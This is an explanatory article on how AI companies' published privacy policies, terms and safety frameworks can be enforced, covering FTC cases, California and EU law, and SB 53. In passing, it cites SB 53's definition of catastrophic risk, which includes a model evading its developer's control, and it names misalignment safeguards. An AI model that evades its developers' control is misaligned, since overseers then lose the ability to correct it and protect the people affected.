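# Holding AI companies to their published safety and privacy commitments

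## What companies publish and what accountability requires

AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish a good deal about what they will do with users' conversations, how they test new models, and when they would hold a model back. Some of this material contains published commitments, which are statements that a company will or will not do something, specific enough for someone to check against the company's conduct. The companies wrote most of these texts themselves and can usually rewrite them.

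Constantin (2026) reported in mid-August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its main safety policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach that policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. Anyone checking whether OpenAI then treated Astra as it had promised would first need to establish which version of the policy applied on the day of the announcement.

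### The kinds of document

A privacy policy describes what personal data a company collects, how it uses the data and how long it keeps it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) commits the company to removing data from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. The exceptions are data that the company needs to keep longer for legal, security or fraud reasons, and data that it has already separated from the user's identity for training.

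Terms of service are a contract that the user accepts by using the product. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) commits the company to giving at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user's position. The terms also state that the privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", so the policy's deletion promise is not part of the contract.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the policy behind the Astra decision. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy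 a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, such as biology or cybersecurity, until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out whose instructions a model should follow when those of OpenAI, a software developer and a user conflict, and Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. These rules are awkward to treat as commitments because a company can train a model to follow a rule without being able to guarantee that it will. A chatbot breaking a rule therefore does not by itself prove that the company broke its word.

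Finally, companies make pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven US companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A few are concrete. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, including the safety evaluations they had run, and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who found weaknesses. Others are too vague to break, such as the promises to "work toward" sharing information and to "prioritize" research on societal risks.

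Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the frontier could therefore release its most powerful model yet without those commitments applying. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closes that gap by using the company's own most advanced model as the benchmark. Neither version has a fixed end date; the companies "intend" the pledges to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. EPIC observed in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement contained no method for holding the companies accountable. The Associated Press likewise noted, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), the lack of detail on who would audit them.

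Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the second set of pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more joined later. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than the White House one. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained the changes and their reasons. They could also withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or would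 reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Researchers have since scored how well companies kept both sets of pledges, and the American and British governments that collected them have left office.

### Commitments, goals, predictions and statements of fact

These documents all mix different kinds of sentences, which are easy to confuse because the subject and even the numbers can stay the same. The sentences in this table are invented.

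| Kind of sentence | About privacy | About safety | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | We will delete a chat within 30 days of your request. | We will publish test results before we release a model. | A chat still on the servers on day 31; a release with no results |
| Goal | We aim to delete chats within 30 days. | We are working towards publishing test results before release. | Very little, short of proof that nobody tried |
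| Prediction | We expect deletion to take under 30 days by next year. | We expect to have test results ready before our next release. | The event does not happen, though the company may simply have guessed wrong |
| Present fact | We delete chats within 30 days. | We publish test results before each release. | Evidence of a different practice when the company made the statement |

A single document can mix predictions, commitments and non-binding plans. On its page about the RSP, Anthropic (2026) wrote in April that it expects to make further changes to the policy, all of which "will be logged both on this page and in a changelog". That sentence predicts changes and commits Anthropic to logging them. The same page has a long October 2024 account of planned safeguards, which Anthropic labels "non-binding".

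A company can also go from stating a goal to reporting that it has met it without ever making a promise. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk) "an aspirational north star". Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced them. If that is accurate, it is real progress, but OpenAI could drop safety cases next year without contradicting either statement.

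Statements of present fact deserve more suspicion than they usually get, since they read like promises. OpenAI's privacy policy says "We don't 'sell' Personal Data", but adds that the company may share limited data with marketing partners for targeted advertising. The statement depends on a legal meaning of "sell" and describes only current practice. The present tense can also express a commitment, and most readers would take "We do not deploy" in a safety framework as a rule for future releases. xAI's framework refers to thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which does not commit it to using them.

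### Bovens's account of accountability

Even a firm commitment is not enough by itself. The usual starting point for working out what else is needed is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

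Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include possible consequences or only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens held that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He chose the broader word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still obtain redress. Consequences may be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

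Transparency is therefore not the same as accountability, since a company can publish a report on its website without having to answer to anyone in particular. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and companies have not been delegated public power. His definition still applies to them because it covers organisations as well as officials and does not require the forum to be the actor's superior. The obligation to answer to a forum fits companies less well. Bovens accepted that an actor can impose this obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but he found that when public agencies answer to interest groups and clients, those groups often lack the power to judge and sanction.

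The definition does not explicitly include a standard for judging conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who does include one when he says that accountability involves "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct". Bovens thought legal accountability was the least ambiguous form because courts apply detailed legal standards. A published commitment can provide the standard where no statute does, if it meets four requirements that follow from the definition.

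### What a text needs to serve as a standard

To pass judgement, a forum needs wording clear enough that two fair-minded readers with the same facts would mostly agree on whether the company complied. A number helps only if the commitment's scope is equally clear. Brittney Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

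Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, so the forum also needs a fixed, dated copy of the text that applied at the time. A revision log (a dated public record of changes) shows when the text changed, and a redline (a copy marking every word added or removed) shows how. Anthropic lists every version of its RSP by effective date, with redlines for some, and logs summaries of changes to its privacy policy in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). OpenAI's privacy policy links to the previous version. The policy's change clause requires OpenAI only to post the new text and date on the page, unless the law requires other notice.

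Someone outside the responsible team must also be able to find out what the company did. Otherwise the forum can't compare the company's conduct with the published text.

The last requirement is a forum that can order a remedy or impose a penalty. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to individual arbitration, unless the user opts out in time or goes to small claims court. The terms also bar class actions and cap the company's liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. The arbitration clause covers any claim relating to the services, so it presumably covers complaints about the privacy policy too, although that policy is not part of the contract.

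Disputes over safety frameworks often have no outside forum. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher alleges that the Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and that OpenAI did not clearly meet that standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity. No independent body existed that could settle the question before release. OpenAI has internal reviewers, including a board committee on safety and security, but outsiders have no right to bring a case to them.

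### Two invented promises

Suppose a chatbot company writes, "We will delete any conversation within 30 days of your request." The deadline is checkable, but "delete" is less so because it leaves open whether backups count, or copies without the user's name. A user can save the dated policy on the day of the request, but verifying the deletion is harder. A conversation can disappear from the screen and remain on the servers, and if the user formally asks what data the company still holds, the company compiles the answer. Finding somewhere to complain is easier, at least in places where the user can go to a data protection authority.

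Suppose the same company writes, "We will not release a model that poses unacceptable risks." This fails because the company decides what is unacceptable. A better draft would be: "Before we release any model, a named outside laboratory will run a specified biological-weapons test. We will publish the score on release day, and we will not release a model that scores above 20%." The words "any model" close the loophole that xAI used, and the release, the report and the score would all be public. But if the company released a model that scored 35%, a reader who noticed would have no data to reclaim, probably no loss to sue over and no obvious office to complain to. The company could also raise the limit to 40% the week before release, and a revision log would record the change but not prevent it.

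So the two promises fail for different reasons. There may be a forum for the privacy promise, but the company's conduct is hidden. A well-drafted safety promise can make the company's conduct visible and still leave nobody with the power to act on it.

### Who can hold a company to its word

Users see their own accounts, the notices they receive and whatever the company publishes. They see only as much about safety testing as the company chooses to show. They do use the privacy tools they have. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 requests for access to data and 751,976 for deletion, worldwide, in 2024. OpenAI reports completing about 98% of the deletion requests "in whole or in part", which doesn't separate full deletions from partial ones.

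Staff see far more than outsiders do, including tests that a company skipped or ran late, but they lack a safe way to speak. They need a complaint route, a channel for reporting broken commitments to someone who can investigate or act. Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. In March 2026 it published an update that lets employees inquire informally about possible violations.

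Investors can question management and withhold further funding, which would be a serious consequence in Bovens's sense, but it is doubtful that they would do so to enforce a safety promise. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing providers behind the largest models will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. If Hermle and Leicht are right, investors are more likely to punish a company for keeping an expensive promise than for breaking it.

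Watchdogs work from public texts and public releases, and they are good at catching changes in wording. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded for Open Terms Archive that Anthropic, which had previously needed users' agreement to train on their conversations, would start doing so unless they objected. Checking companies' conduct is harder. When Google released an upgraded reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model in February 2026, the Midas Project asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that the existing evaluations applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones, which the group had no power to see.

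Regulators can demand internal records where a statute gives them that power. Without one, governments depend on companies' goodwill. The Seoul signatories agreed to share unpublished details with their home governments, but nothing in the text obliges them to prove that they have done so. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. However, regulators can't always enforce a company's best-known safety document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit such laws, and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond them. Regulators and watchdogs may therefore hold the same company to different documents.

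## Legal analysis: when consumer law binds a company to its own words

U.S. consumer law forbids companies to mislead their customers, and breaking a published commitment can mislead them. No general U.S. law, however, requires a company to keep every promise it publishes. The main federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it.

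A voluntary statement becomes enforceable in stages. Once a company publishes it to users or potential buyers, the statement counts as a representation to consumers. If the company then acts differently, the FTC can investigate, and it can issue a complaint if it has reason to believe that the company broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest. The company can fight the charges at a hearing and then in a federal appeals court, or it can settle. If it loses or settles, the FTC orders it to stop and often adds duties such as record-keeping.

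For a first broken promise, a company usually risks an order and some repayment rather than a fine. If it then violates a final order, it owes up to $10,000 per violation under the text of the statute, which inflation adjustments have since raised above $50,000. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

### What deception and unfairness mean

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out the elements that all deception cases share:

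- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
- The consumers in question are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If reasonable people could take a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the company answers for the false one.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety.

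A headline can still be misleading even if the small print corrects it, because the FTC looks at the overall impression and accepts that many people read only the headline.

The unfairness test grew out of the FTC's *Commission Statement of Policy on the Scope of the Consumer Unfairness Jurisdiction*, which dates from 1980. Congress wrote the test into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n), in 1994. A practice is unfair, as an outline from ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, puts the same three parts, if it:

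- causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- leaves them no reasonable way to avoid that injury themselves; and
- does not bring benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury.

Deception depends on what the company led people to believe. The FTC can also allege unfairness based on how the company's conduct affects people, even when every statement the company made was accurate on the day it appeared. This makes unfairness especially important when the company has rewritten the promise.

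### Two promises under the tests

The hypothetical chatbot company promises to delete any conversation within 30 days of a request. Suppose it keeps some of them in backups for a year. The promise is an express claim, so the FTC would presume it is material. A reasonable user would understand "delete" to mean that the company no longer has the conversation, so the backups would probably make the claim misleading unless the company had disclosed them prominently. The main difficulty would still be proving what was on the company's servers.

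Suppose the company changes "30 days" to "five years" in March and applies the new period to conversations from January. A deception case is awkward because neither version was false when the company published it. An unfairness case fits better, since users typed in their medical and family troubles under the old rule and cannot take them back. The FTC would have to show a substantial injury, such as a greater risk of exposure. The company could point to benefits, such as better models, but it would have trouble explaining why it could not have obtained them by asking permission.

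Suppose the same company promises not to release any model that scores above 20% on an outside laboratory's biological-weapons test, then releases one that scores 35%. The FTC could easily show that the claim was false, because the score is public, but would find it harder to show that the claim was material. It could rely on its presumptions that express claims and safety claims are material. The company would reply that its safety framework is written for governments and researchers, that the danger falls mainly on people other than its customers, and that nobody chooses a chatbot for everyday uses like recipes because of a weapons threshold. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the company had used the test in its advertising, for example to schools or hospitals.

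The broken safety promise hardly matters under the unfairness test. Releasing a model that creates a serious enough risk of injury may be unfair even if the company promised nothing, and breaking a promise does not turn a remote or speculative risk into a substantial injury. The company would also point to the benefits that millions of people get from the model. If it had raised the limit from 20% to 40% a week before release, the FTC could not complain of a retroactive change, because the company would hold nothing that people had given it in return for the 20% limit, except perhaps prepaid subscriptions.

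Privacy promises fit consumer law more easily than safety promises because the customer gives up something identifiable, on stated terms, and remains exposed to a later change in those terms. Privacy promises are also usually definite. For example, a company either rented out an address or did not. A safety promise can be just as precise, but it typically concerns future products and protects people who are not customers.

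### Gateway Learning and 1Health

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents. In its online privacy policy, it promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give out information about children under 13. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), it began renting customers' details to marketers in April 2003, along with their children's age ranges and gender. Gateway did not rewrite the sharing clause to allow disclosure to "reputable companies" until June 20. It did not tell customers about the change, and it kept renting out data collected before the change until about July 1.

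Gateway rented out data while its policy ruled this out, which the FTC called deceptive. The June rewrite removed that contradiction for the parents' details, so the FTC alleged instead that using older data under the new clause was unfair. It also alleged deception because Gateway had promised to notify customers of material changes but only posted the new policy, without indicating what had changed.

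The injury described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) was modest: unwanted direct mail and telemarketing calls. Under the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004), the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned and could not share the older data unless customers opted in. It also needed opt-in consent before applying any future material change to data it already held. For five years it had to keep dated copies of its privacy statements, which amounted to something close to a revision log, though only the FTC could demand to see it. The order was due to end in September 2024.

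The FTC described this as its first case about a material change to a privacy policy when it announced the settlement. Howard Beales, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

The FTC went further against 1Health, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene. Until April 2020 the company's policy allowed it to share personal information only for narrow purposes, such as having a laboratory analyse a sample. Revised policies that year also allowed sharing with pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers, which could use the information for marketing. The changes applied to people who had bought a kit years earlier, and 1Health did not contact them or ask for their consent.

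1Health had not yet started the wider sharing. *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc., Complaint*, which the FTC issued in September 2023, concedes this but notes that the company could start at any time without further notice. The FTC still charged that adopting the new terms was unfair, because access to genetic data without permission can lead to discrimination and to economic or reputational harm. The FTC's press release is less precise and lists limited sharing among the promises the company failed to keep. A reader who saw only the release might conclude that supermarkets had received people's DNA results, which the complaint does not allege.

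The other four charges were for deception. One closely resembles the invented deletion promise. 1Health had told customers that deleting their data would remove it "from all of our servers", but it kept no inventory of what it stored and so, the FTC alleged, could not always find the data to delete. This suggests that the FTC need not prove what is on a server if it can show that the company had no way to keep its promise.

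1Health agreed to pay $75,000, which the FTC intended to use for refunds. The FTC's *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc., Decision and Order* requires the company to get customers' express consent before disclosing health data to third parties, with limited exceptions, and to ask for that consent separately from any privacy policy or terms of service. To qualify for an exception when the business is sold, the buyer must agree to honour the privacy policy in force when 1Health collected the data, and must ask customers before materially changing how it treats that data.

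Neither company admitted the violations, and no court ruled on either case. The settlements are therefore good evidence of what the FTC considers illegal but weaker evidence of how a judge would rule. All five commissioners voted for the Gateway settlement, and all three then in office voted for the final 1Health order.

### The 2024 warning and the FTC in 2026

In February 2024, FTC staff applied both cases to AI. They wrote that companies seeking more training data may get it from their own users, whose privacy the companies have promised to protect. The staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to start training AI on people's data and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or the privacy policy. The warning applies less clearly to openly announced changes, such as Anthropic's 2025 switch to training on conversations unless users object.

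The post stated staff views under Lina Khan, the FTC chair appointed by President Biden, and created no new rule. It was apparently still on the agency's website in late May 2026. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that the FTC had taken down at least three other AI-related posts from Khan's tenure, so leaving this one up is some evidence, though weak, that the agency supports it.

The FTC's priorities have changed. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence And* (2026). A month later Chris Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, told a conference that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking. The National Law Review's *FTC Signals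 Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) adds that he expected privacy enforcement to continue, with children's privacy playing a large part. FTC leaders have also stressed a move away from novel uses of Section 5, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*.

None of this withdraws the warning. The objection in Rytr was to punishing a company for what its customers might do with a tool, whereas quietly rewriting a privacy policy is the company's own act. The FTC has also kept pursuing false statements. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes an FTC action against several firms that advertised an "Active Listening" service, which supposedly used conversations picked up by smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms falsely claimed to have consumers' consent.

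In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that comes closer to the 2024 post. It concerns AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed aims. Holland & Knight report that a company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing such aims, but only if the disclosure is conspicuous enough to change what users expect. Burying it in the terms of service would not be enough. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the proposal on other grounds, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

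The FTC does not appear to have explicitly endorsed or disowned the 2024 post. It would probably still act on facts like Gateway's, since a Republican-led commission adopted that theory in 2004 and it is hardly novel. It is less clear that the present leadership would charge a company, as in 1Health, for changing its terms before it had acted on the new wording. An AI company that quietly rewrites its terms in 2026 is taking a legal risk, but perhaps a smaller one than in 2024.

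### Defences a company can raise

A company accused of breaking its word may reply that the statement was only vague praise. The FTC generally does not pursue "puffing", exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But it once rejected this defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase reinforced its other grossly exaggerated claims. 1Health's website mixed slogans such as "your privacy is our top priority" with checkable claims, and the FTC based its deception charges on the checkable claims. It used the slogans as evidence that the company knew its customers cared about privacy. An AI company that writes "safety is at the heart of everything we do" has probably not made an enforceable promise, but it will find it harder to argue later that customers did not care about safety.

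Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives a company only limited protection. "We believe this model is safe" can be deceptive if the company does not honestly believe it, or if reasonable readers would take it as a statement of fact, such as that the company had tested the model adequately.

A company may also reply that it meant what it wrote and later changed its plans. This defence is a serious obstacle for a private plaintiff alleging fraud, who generally has to prove that the company never intended to keep the promise. The FTC does not have to prove intent, and its 1983 letter lists failure to perform promised services among the practices it has treated as deceptive. The defence is stronger when the statement was a goal or prediction, or when the company publicly dropped the plan before anyone acted on it. It is weakest when the company abandons the plan but leaves the statement up, as Gateway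 did for about two months.

Companies also point to clauses that let them change their policies. 1Health had reserved the right to change its policy at any time and stated in capital letters that continued use of its services meant agreement. The FTC brought the charge anyway, and the clause was a poor fit for customers who had bought a kit, read their results and had no reason to return. Gateway's policy also anticipated changes and offered an opt-out. In both cases, the FTC treated such a clause as no substitute for consent when the company already held the data. Section 5 still allows a company to offer new customers worse terms if it describes them accurately.

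The last defence is that nobody read the promise or lost anything by it. This is weak against the FTC, because a statement need only be likely to mislead, and the agency regards materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept". Under the unfairness test the FTC must show substantial injury, but in Gateway it considered junk mail and sales calls enough. The defence is stronger in private lawsuits, where reliance and loss often decide the case.

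### Contracts and amendment clauses

The FTC Act gives consumers no private right of action, so a user who wants to sue needs another legal basis, most obviously contract. In a contract claim, the user must show that the promise was part of an agreement, that the company broke it and, to recover damages, that the breach caused a loss.

Privacy policies often fail the first requirement. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, passengers sued over its website privacy policy. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the claims in 2004. It held that the policy was a general statement, not a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read it. Other courts have been more willing to treat a privacy policy as a contract, particularly where the terms of service incorporate it, but OpenAI's terms expressly exclude its privacy policy. A safety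 framework is even less likely to qualify as a contract, since users do not usually accept it when they sign up, and the people it protects may have no dealings with the company.

If there is a contract, the next dispute is likely to be over the amendment clause. US courts often enforce changes when the company gives clear notice and the customer keeps using the service, but they are less likely to enforce changes made without notice. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including an arbitration clause, without telling an existing customer. A federal appeals court held that the customer was not bound, because people have no duty to keep checking a website in case the other side has changed the contract.

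Even with proper notice, a change may not bind a customer who could not have foreseen it. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a bank had sent its customers a new arbitration clause with their bills, relying on its right to change the terms of their accounts. A California appeals court held that this right covered only the kinds of subject in the original agreement, so the bank could not add a wholly new one. A company that can change any term at any time also takes a risk, because if it can cancel its own obligations whenever it likes, a court may find that it never promised anything and refuse to enforce the agreement in its favour. This gives companies a reason to accept limits on their power to change terms, such as the 30 days' notice in OpenAI's terms.

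### Who may sue in California

Many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs base a claim on a violation of another statute, such as California's online privacy law. A website or online service violates that law if it breaks its own posted privacy policy, either knowingly and wilfully or negligently and materially.

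Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Voters then restricted private suits to people who suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" as a result of the challenged practice. Private plaintiffs can obtain only an injunction and restitution of what they lost. The state's attorney general, district attorneys and certain county and city lawyers need not show any loss, and they can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

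Someone who pays for a product because of a false claim can have lost enough to sue. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." sue over foreign parts, although the locks worked, because the buyers said they would not otherwise have bought them. Someone who paid for a chatbot because the company had promised not to train on conversations could make the same argument. A user of the free version has paid nothing, and courts have disagreed about whether personal data count as property. To sue over a safety promise, a plaintiff would have to be a paying customer who can credibly say that the safety framework affected the purchase, and there are probably only a few such customers.

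Watchdog groups may be able to sue where most users could not. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the same court held that an organisation can meet the "lost money or property" requirement if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. Resources spent on the lawsuit itself do not count. A group that already monitored AI companies and had to divert staff to deal with a broken commitment might therefore meet the requirement, though it would still have to prove that the practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

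### European rules

European Union law is stricter about one-sided amendments. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business change a contract without a valid reason specified in the contract. However, a business may reserve the right to change an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. Most chatbot subscriptions fit this exception. But leaving does not retrieve old conversations, so a clause that allowed changes to apply to data already collected would be harder to defend as fair.

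The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 resembles the American deception test in prohibiting misleading statements that are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. Unlike the FTC's 1983 letter, it also has a rule about voluntary codes of conduct. A business can break the law by failing to honour a code if it has told consumers that it is bound by the code and the commitment is "firm and is capable of being verified", rather than aspirational. AI companies' Seoul pledges might qualify as a code, and some of them, such as publishing a safety framework by a set date, are firm enough. A claimant would still have to show an effect on consumers' decisions, so materiality remains a problem.

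The greatest practical difference is who can bring a case. Under a 2020 directive, approved consumer organisations can go to court over breaches of either set of rules, and they can obtain an injunction without proving that any individual consumer lost anything.

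## Laws and agreements that make safety frameworks binding

Under consumer law, a company is usually liable for a broken safety promise only if the promise mattered to its customers. SB 53, a California law in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can enforce this without showing that the framework mattered to customers, or that any of them read it or lost money. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union has its own rules. OpenAI has also signed an agreement with California's attorney general that it cannot end on its own.

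### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or has started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027. Because the threshold measures computing power rather than danger, a company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing could release it without the law's duties applying to that model.

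A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the statute itself sets no threshold.

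The framework concerns only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The duty to comply therefore probably doesn't cover promises about other harms, such as those to teenage users.

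A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute does not define "material", and it does not require the company to publish a redline or keep old versions online. No official has to approve the justification.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can compare it with the public one.

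Frontier developers of any size must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim of compliance can still break the law.

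The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The grounds are failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report a serious incident and failing to comply with the company's own framework. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's client alert in the National Law Review, leaves the last ground out of its list of penalties, although that ground makes a framework enforceable. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones appear to face no fine under it. The statute does not explain how to count violations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

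Only the attorney general can bring such a case. Users and watchdogs cannot sue, although staff who suffer retaliation for reporting a violation can. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a company can break its framework without causing one.

### Changing a rule before a release, and breaking it first

Suppose the invented chatbot company is a large frontier developer. Its framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 20% on an outside laboratory's biological-weapons test, and its next model scores 35%.

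The company could weaken the rule openly. On June 1 it adopts a limit of 40% and publishes the new framework, explaining that competitors have already released comparable models. It releases the model on June 8. It has probably complied with SB 53, because the model is within the limit that applied on the release date and the company published the change well within the 30-day deadline. The attorney general could object if the explanation was materially false, but the statute does not require a good explanation. The company still has to summarise the test result in its release report, so anyone who saved the old framework can see that the model would have exceeded the old limit.

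The statute's wording does not settle whether the company may adopt the 40% limit privately on June 1, release the model on June 8 and publish the change on June 30. The 30-day rule seems to allow this, but the only framework the public could read on June 8 had a 20% limit, and the statute arguably requires the company to comply with the same text it publishes. If the company stated on release day that it had followed its framework, readers would have taken that to mean the 20% limit.

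Now suppose the company releases the model on June 8 with the 20% limit still in force and changes the limit on June 15. Even if it publishes the change on time, it has already failed to comply. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the release, and perhaps another $1 million if the release report claimed compliance.

The company might reply that it understood the limit to apply only to a different type of model, much as xAI did about its honesty threshold. If a court agreed, there would be no breach. If the court found that reading mistaken but reasonable, the good-faith exception would protect the company's claim to have complied but would not excuse the release itself, because the exception applies only to statements.

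SB 53 clearly penalises a company only if it breaks its own safety framework before amending it. A company that expects to miss its own limit therefore has a strong reason to amend the framework first, even though the same model reaches the public either way.

### The best-known policy may not be the enforceable one

The invented company had only one framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a well-known safety policy and separate documents for legal compliance, and a promise in the safety policy may not appear in the compliance documents.

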